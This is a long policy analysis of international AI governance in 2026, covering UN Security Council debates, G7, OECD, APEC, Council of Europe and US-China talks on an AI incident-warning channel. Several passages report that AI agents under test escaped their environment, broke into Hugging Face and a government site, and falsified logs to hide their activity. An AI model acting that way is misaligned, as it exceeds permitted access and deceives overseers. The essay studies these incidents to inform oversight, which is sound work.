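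The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. An incident in July prompted it, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

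Kingdon would have called this a focusing event, and France happened to hold the Council's monthly presidency, which let it choose the subject of a special meeting. Barrot later explained his reasons in an essay in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He wrote that the incidents showed models can act outside the limits their makers set, and that governments would be naive to think they had heard about every incident. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France also argued at the meeting that AI spreads expertise people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. That argument brought the subject within the Council's remit of peace and security.

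While the Council was meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files.

### What the briefers asked for

Amodei made three proposals to the Council, according to dpa-AFX (2026). He proposed that states make narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed that they build model evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, and set common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also mentions a request for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

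The ban would be the easiest of these to adopt and might change the least. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons for the states that have joined it, and Security Council resolution 1540 covers terrorists. A new agreement would matter only if it specified what developers must do to stop their models from helping to make such weapons, and those requirements would be much harder to agree on. Testing standards are more contentious from the start because they would apply directly to companies such as Amodei's.

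Altman was less specific. He wanted governments that answer to their citizens to set standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. He warned that people could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to impose its views on everyone else.

Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, also asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and criticised stories about AI that rely on fear. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American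 tools were more restricted. Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, so the recommendation suits it commercially, but the July attack gave him a real example to support it.

Bengio went furthest, calling for the licensing of frontier AI and urging governments to create binding international rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, adding that companies which said they would slow down if they could were able to do so. He responded to suspicions that the warnings were a marketing stunt by saying that independent experts had confirmed what the agents did. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which makes no policy recommendations, so the call for licensing was presumably his own.

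### How the governments answered

Speaking for the United States, Kratsios rejected most of this. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He wanted bodies like the Council to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise, and he said rapid progress was no reason to pause. The previous day, President Trump had told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He had also introduced a new official name for the technology, "super intelligence", which Kratsios used in the Council, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* noted. In American usage, the term now refers to AI in general and does not imply a proven level of capability.

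Britain and France took the opposite side. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with technology leaders that the world could not rely on them alone to prevent disasters, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France's Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, while giving development equal weight with security. He also accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Russia's position was closer to the American one than its voting record suggests. Its deputy ambassador said that human control of AI came first, but that each state should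 decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The United States and Russia, which both hold vetoes, had therefore spoken against international controls.

The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, and no Council resolution on frontier AI had followed by early December. Barrot described the meeting as the first step in an effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. He next took part in a video meeting outside the UN on the oversight of advanced AI, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister organised in late October. El Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي* reports that he called there for common rules and a way to enforce them on states and companies.

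Of the proposals, incident reporting probably has the best prospects. Amodei, Altman and Delangue all asked for it, and it fits China's request for emergency response. Kratsios's argument that governments should understand the technology before regulating it also supports incident reporting, because that understanding requires knowing when the technology fails.

### A divided vote in November 2026

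According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Member states were still divided in late November, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all of them, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, and the United States and the EU objected. Russian media count 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47.

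The title of the Russian draft resolution expresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported. The draft's 13 points affirm the UN's central role in discussions of AI, call for wider access in developing countries and respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and warn against letting a few companies and states monopolise the technology. The draft does not cover military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it.

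European governments had voted for the panel in February, so in November they probably objected to the wording or the sponsors rather than the panel itself. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that the West disliked the passages on sharing technology and was trying to delay important decisions. The full Assembly was due to vote in December and will probably adopt the text, since the same states vote there. The text is more about who should control AI than about how to test a dangerous model.

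### Is the UN the right place?

The main argument for governing AI through the UN is that every state belongs to it. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance (cited in Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Some rules also need nearly universal support. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons, for example, is much less effective if a laboratory can move to a country that never signed it.

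States can attend a forum without agreeing, as the New Delhi declaration showed. The General Assembly has an advantage over the summits because it can vote, so a single government cannot remove a sentence by refusing to sign. But a majority cannot compel the minority, and a resolution with 57 votes against it is a weak basis for common rules.

Critics also say that the UN is too slow. The Stimson Center argues that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus, and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The record supports this criticism, since the global dialogue promised in the Compact held its first session 22 months later, and several generations of frontier models came out in that time. However, the UN moves faster once a body exists. The scientific panel published an account of the July attack on Hugging Face in September, in time for the Council's meeting.

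The criticism that UN discussions are too abstract is harder to answer. One participant in Tanner and colleagues' forum suggested that the UN should act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. That role is sensible, but it would leave the detailed work on testing and incident reports to others.

American opposition is the most serious obstacle, because the United States is home to most of the leading developers and has a veto in the Council. The Assembly can outvote it, as it did over the panel, but cannot make an American company open a model to inspectors. Lovelace's warning about authoritarian influence also became somewhat more credible in November, when Belarus and North Korea co-sponsored the Assembly's text. But the American opposition is recent. In 2024 the United States drafted the Assembly's first AI resolution and convened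 the Council's second meeting on AI, and a later administration could change course again. The Dialogue's current mandate will have expired by then unless member states extend it.

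## What have the G7, the OECD, APEC and China's new AI organisation done?

Groups with few members should reach agreement more easily than the United Nations, as the G7 did in 2023 when it adopted a code of conduct for AI developers that covers both misuse and loss of control. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI five months later. Smaller groups have achieved less on frontier risk since then. Several have turned to child safety, supply chains or economic growth, and the only treaty they have produced has large exemptions.

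### The G7's code and the OECD's questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 at their summit in Japan, which chaired the group that year. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

The code recommends 11 actions for developers. The first is to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using tests by their own staff and by independent outsiders. The risks named include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Other actions include publishing their systems' capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model.

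The G7's code is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, and the G7 addressed it directly to the companies. But the code sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, and no government can penalise a company for ignoring it.

The G7 has no permanent staff, so it asked the OECD to find out whether developers were following the code. The OECD tried out a questionnaire in 2024 and opened it to all developers in February 2025. Companies answer questions under seven headings, such as how they evaluate risks and how they handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as firms that are not frontier developers, such as the Japanese telephone company KDDI.

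The OECD does not check companies' answers. If a company writes that it tests each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, readers learn only that it claims to run such a test, not how hard the test was or how the model did. The reports are still useful, because a published claim gives journalists, investors and regulators something to hold the company to. They would be more useful if someone outside the company could inspect the evidence.

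The G7 leaders left the process out of their Évian texts, a month after its May 2026 update, and adopted nine declarations on other subjects. In the declaration on children's online safety, according to Tanner and colleagues, they called for AI systems suited to the user's age, such as chatbots that change their language for children. The leaders also wanted to replace separate national rules with a common framework for advanced economies.

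The leaders did discuss AI more widely, mainly supply chain security, infrastructure and the sharing of information about incidents. The Hiroshima code already covers incident sharing, so the G7 had an instrument for a subject its leaders cared about. They may have thought the Hiroshima process could run without them, or some governments, particularly the American one, may not have wanted to endorse it again.

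The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. In 2025 it proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. Governments that want the incident reporting that company heads requested at the Security Council could start from this format, but would still have to decide who must report and how soon after an incident.

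### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has gone further by drafting a legally binding treaty. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

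A country that ratifies the convention must make sure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must require assessments of a system's risks, repeat them as the system changes, and give people a way to complain if AI has seriously affected their rights. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend some uses. Each country reports to a conference of the parties on its progress, but no court enforces the convention.

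Governments have more freedom in how they regulate private companies. They must address the risks that companies create, but they can either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". This choice matters because most frontier models come from private companies, and a government could claim to meet the obligation with fairly light rules.

The convention does not mention loss of control or set special duties for the most capable models. Its requirement to assess and reduce risks could apply to them, and it provides for testing before first use where appropriate. Three exemptions limit its reach:

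- National defence is outside the convention.
- A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

OpenAI could argue that the convention's research exemption covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the company was still evaluating the agents. The victims could answer that breaking into other people's computers interferes with their rights, which brings the testing back within the convention. The victims' argument seems stronger for that incident, but they could make it only after something had gone wrong. A dangerous experiment that stays inside the laboratory would probably remain exempt.

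The convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not entered into force by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve a treaty on AI rules.

### China's organisation and America's supply chains

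At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety group, lists its three goals as deepening cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and coordinating governance so that AI is beneficial. Chinese officials named Shanghai as the tentative headquarters but gave few other details.

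That November, President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi (2025) said he hoped the organisation would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair".

Safety is a small part of these aims. Most of the practical proposals are in a separate document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the 2025 conference. It calls for risk assessments, emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats. It also proposes that countries share platforms for safety tests and accept one another's results. If that worked, a regulator in Brazil could rely on a test done in Shanghai.

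Concordia AI questioned how much would follow from the plan, because the conference had issued it rather than the central government, and nobody had publicly named a ministry to carry it out. At the same conference, a meeting of ministers from more than 30 countries and international organisations focused more on the development gap than on safety. Tanner and colleagues report that a year later China's main planning agency released another action plan, with "security governance" as one of eight areas, and a state-linked research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. China keeps returning to testing but has not yet shown that the new organisation will test models.

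The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which is concerned with supply chains, including those for rare earths, the metals used in much modern electronics. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that favoured growth.

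| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| Signatories in mid-2026 | 29 | 24 |
| Main purpose | Wider access to AI, joint innovation and coordinated governance | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| Founding text | Agreement to establish an organisation | Non-binding declaration |
| Nearest thing to frontier safety | "Coordinated governance"; testing appears in a separate plan | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

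Pax Silica's first practical project is a system that would certify the origin of chips and minerals so that they clear customs faster. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed another text in San Francisco, a framework for protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* outlines the framework but mentions no duty to test models.

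Guarding data centres well can reduce the risk of misuse, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Supply chains could matter even more, because training a frontier model requires a very large number of advanced chips. The countries that control those chips could in principle refuse them to developers who skip safety tests. Pax Silica's members have not announced any such plan, and their stated concerns are reliable supply and trusted partners.

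The two groups therefore compete for influence without offering rival systems of AI safety. At present, neither would give much help to a country worried about losing control of AI.

### What APEC's leaders agreed in Shenzhen

APEC works by consensus, so it is a better test of what Washington and Beijing can both accept. In December 2025, China presented its priorities as the 2026 host and asked members to work together on frontier technologies and make their technical standards compatible, according to Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen*.

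On 23 July, APEC ministers meeting in Chengdu agreed to promote digital technology and AI across the region, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The next day, a forum on AI in the same city issued APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). The first of its four priorities, according to APEC's summary (2026), is "promoting the secure development and deployment of AI". The others concern adoption, innovation and wider participation.

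China wanted the leaders to go further, and in mid-November it proposed a statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being at the last senior officials' meeting before the summit. The proposal combined wider use of AI with action on the risks of unsafe development, according to an APEC release reported by El Balad. Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meetings, told reporters on 17 November that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI after discussing its safe deployment, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The day before, the United States had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

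APEC leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November. In the innovation section of the English version (APEC, 2026), AI appears only in the title of an earlier document, the APEC AI Initiative. The leaders "commend APEC's efforts to advance discussions on digital and emerging technologies", including that initiative. They also encourage members to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". The section does not mention AI governance, testing or loss of control.

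The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology, which may be the result of China's proposal. The published version is about using "digital and emerging technologies" for employment and prosperity, and it promotes retraining, better digital access and help for small firms (APEC, 2026). These aims are sensible for an economic forum, but they would do little to prevent unsafe development.

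APEC leaders used the term "artificial intelligence" freely in 2025. It appears in the second paragraph of that year's declaration, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, and in the title of the AI Initiative that APEC (2025) published. The change to "digital and emerging technologies" most likely came from a dispute over wording, since the phrase avoids both "AI" and "SI", the American abbreviation for super intelligence. Taiwan's delegation said that members were still arguing over terms including these two the night before, according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation warned against treating the argument as simply China against the United States.

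The English version refers to misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", while the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), refers to misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The Chinese may be a translation of an earlier draft, which would suggest that negotiators came close to naming AI, or the Chinese side may have preferred its own wording. APEC works in English, so the vaguer English phrase is the safer guide to what all 21 members accepted.

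Trump told the other leaders why his government would not accept more. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Asianet Newsable. He acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, but he opposed any international body or rule to deal with them.

At the business summit held alongside the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further and called for regional cooperation on safe AI and its risks, as ABC Color's *Los empresarios de la APEC piden reformar el comercio mundial* (2026) reported. The summit's closing document included a call for AI to remain "controllable and reliable", according to TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses*. No government has to act on that document, which probably made the stronger language easier to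 include.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the Shenzhen Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history. The Standard's report on his briefing, *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026), also described AI governance as one of the summit's priorities. It may well have been one in the discussions, but ABC Color reported that the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance the debate, although observers had expected China to press for AI regulation.

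### The G20 in December

The next large gathering that includes both countries is the G20 summit, which the United States is due to host in Miami in mid-December 2026. The American government announced three themes for its presidency a year in advance: lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. AI fits easily under new technologies, and its demand for electricity fits under energy, but safety rules for frontier models would have to compete with the goal of lighter regulation.

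The host can shape the programme but needs the other members' agreement for a joint text. After Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, a declaration that presents AI as a source of growth looks much more likely than one that sets common tests or limits. Governments that want such tests or limits may have a better chance under Britain's presidency in 2027.

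## What have the United States and China agreed to discuss?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They have not said publicly which incidents the channel will cover or who will run it. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and by early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place.

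### From Geneva to the trade talks

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier in California. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

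Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither country was openly proposing to let a machine launch its missiles, and it included no way to verify compliance. Even so, it remains the clearest limit on AI that both countries have put in writing.

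The Trump administration gave the subject to different officials. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads for the United States, and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks, leads for China. On 7 September 2026, China said only that the two governments were in contact about AI, according to *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (中国网, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

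China's commerce ministry later described the September talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Geneva meeting had taken place outside that mechanism. The advantage of the new arrangement is that Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But trade negotiators look for concessions, and either government could suspend the AI talks during a tariff dispute. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

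### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released a fact sheet late on the last night, and the Chinese government gave its own account the next day.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
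| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning system | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The announcement in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions no such agreement and uses "AI", as Xi did when he met Trump again two months later. China probably accepted that the Americans would use "super intelligence" but did not adopt the term itself. The difference has little practical effect while both governments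 mean the same technology, but it would complicate a joint text because the negotiators would have to choose one term.

The accounts also omit the same details. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Neither government has said how quickly a warning must arrive or whether the country that receives it must reply.

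### What Bessent promised for November

Bessent set out his agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

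Testing is the most substantial item on this list because it concerns what happens before an accident. But an exchange of best practices could range from a slide presentation on published methods to engineers running each other's tests. Such an exchange also wouldn't settle whether developers have to test at all. In a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

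Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions of what they agreed: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are quite different promises. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would be consistent with the second promise but might break the first.

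VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the evidence for the understanding is one official's account of a private conversation. The understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement did, but China has not publicly confirmed it.

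Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the APEC summit he had told the other leaders that he opposed any "globalist" regulation. He may have meant that each country should regulate AI for itself, which would leave room for a warning channel but little for common rules.

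### Did the November exchange take place?

The leaders touched on AI when they spoke in Shenzhen, but the September agreement called for a separate exchange. VOA had reported that officials expected to hold it around or during the APEC summit. On 24 November, after the summit had ended, Caixin still reported that it was scheduled for November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, but did not name its source.

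No announcement of a meeting on that date had appeared by early December, although China's commerce ministry had promptly reported other talks with the United States. On 19 November, it reported that a new trade council had met by video link six days earlier, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. On 25 November, it described two days of farm talks that had ended in Beijing the day before, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

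The silence about AI therefore suggests that the exchange was postponed, but the officials may have met privately because the subject is sensitive, or the governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the exchange. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

### How a warning would have to work

An AI agent that an American company is testing could leave its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and get into the computers of a hospital group in Chengdu. The hospital's engineers would see an intruder coming from American servers, but they could not tell whether it was a runaway program, a criminal or the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate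 attack.

The American government can give that assurance only if it knows about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, the warning depends on a company volunteering that its product has broken into a hospital. Some Chinese experts also favour mandatory reporting. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested that AI could have it as civil aviation does, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish site DonanımHaber.

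A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, however strict the law is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the hospital in Chengdu might discover the break-in before the developer does. Officials therefore need to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. A Chinese official who can send the Americans a list of suspicious addresses and ask whether the activity is theirs may get an answer sooner than one who waits to hear from them.

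The governments also need a threshold for sending warnings, since neither wants a message about every chatbot malfunction. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's threshold would require a warning as soon as the developer discovers the break-in, while Chan's might not require one until the hospital has stopped admitting patients.

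Triolo's version seems better for runaway agents, because a warning is most useful before the damage occurs. It would produce more messages, many about trivial intrusions, but the governments could limit it to break-ins at hospitals, power companies, banks and government offices. A threshold based on harm makes more sense for attacks that people carry out with AI, which Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, treats as a separate category. No government will give notice of its own attack, though it might warn the other government about a criminal gang.

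The message must also reach someone, even at a weekend, in a language they can read. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. A hospital's engineers, for example, need technical details from another engineer much more than they need a call between presidents, so comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone" are misleading here. Sisson makes an exception for incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, which both leaders should hear about quickly. The governments therefore need a technical office that is always open and a rule for when its staff must alert a minister.

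A useful first message could be short:

- when the agent got out, and which addresses it is using;
- which systems it is known to have entered;
- whether the company has stopped it, and how to recognise any copies;
- the name of an engineer who can answer questions.

None of this would reveal how the company built its model. The security flaw that let the agent in is harder to share. The hospital needs to know about it to repair its computers, but thousands of other systems may have the same flaw, and intelligence agencies on both sides collect such flaws for their own use. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could promise to use details of the flaw only for repairs, but neither could check that the other had kept its promise.

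A warning could also be false. A government caught spying might claim that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory. The receiving side can check the technical details against its own records, but this might not expose a careful lie. This is a reason to ask for evidence with each notice and to keep investigating after the first message has eased tensions.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both countries joined after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, is a closer model than the red telephone. It requires a government to report the time, place and type of an accident to any country the accident may affect. But radiation eventually reveals an accident that a government tries to hide, whereas a country that finds an intruder in its computers may never learn who sent it.

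### Do the talks build confidence?

Supporters of the talks expect modest benefits. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure, which would make each side's behaviour easier for the other to predict. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan said Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks.

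The incident channel seems the most likely to build confidence because it requires little trust to begin with. Even if the two countries disagree about chips, Taiwan and who should lead in AI, both can still prefer not to retaliate for an accident. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

McGuire also gave the main reason for doubt, which is that China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side worries that cooperation will help the other. He thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

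Events in November supported the doubters. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met. Bessent, who runs the dialogue, said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The state newspaper China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

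Rivalry hinders some items on Bessent's agenda more than others. It seriously hinders sharing tests, because a good test of a model's hacking ability also shows what the test's designers know about hacking. It matters less for a warning about an AI agent that has already broken into a hospital, since the hospital will probably find out anyway. Chinese advisers at the Hong Kong forum where Gong spoke made a similar distinction, rejecting American company heads' calls to slow development but favouring work with the United States on safety risks.

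A channel can still fail when the countries need it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical office may be less exposed to such decisions than a minister, but its government could still tell its staff not to respond.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could define what counts as an AI incident and name the offices responsible. Those offices could then send each other a practice warning about a fictional incident involving an AI agent in a hospital, to test whether someone responds even on a weekend.

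## Who decides what these meetings discuss, and does membership matter?

The host usually decides what a summit is about, and the most reluctant government decides how much can go into the summit's text. Developing countries, companies and accidents also influence the agenda, though they have affected which subjects come up more than what governments promise.

The host first picks a theme and a guest list. Working groups of officials and outside specialists suggest things the summit could announce. The host turns these into a draft and sends it to other governments, which cross out what they dislike. In the G7, the leaders' personal representatives, called "sherpas", do this work. By the time the leaders arrive, they have little left to negotiate.

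### How the New Delhi text was written

EU documents cover the last weeks of work on the New Delhi declaration, by which time India had already settled the structure. It had framed the summit around "People, Planet, and Progress" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) and set up seven working groups. India chaired each group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The declaration has one section on each group's subject.

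In mid-January 2026 the European Commission announced that it intended to join talks on a text (Council of the EU, *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). On 10 February the Council of the European Union sent member states the revised draft. Two days later officials prepared a paper (Council of the EU, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026) to ask the member states' ambassadors to approve the declaration as a non-binding instrument.

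The whole draft of 10 February is almost identical to the final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Someone corrected the English, for example by changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity", but no promise became stronger or weaker. The summit's 300,000 registered delegates therefore came too late to influence the declaration.

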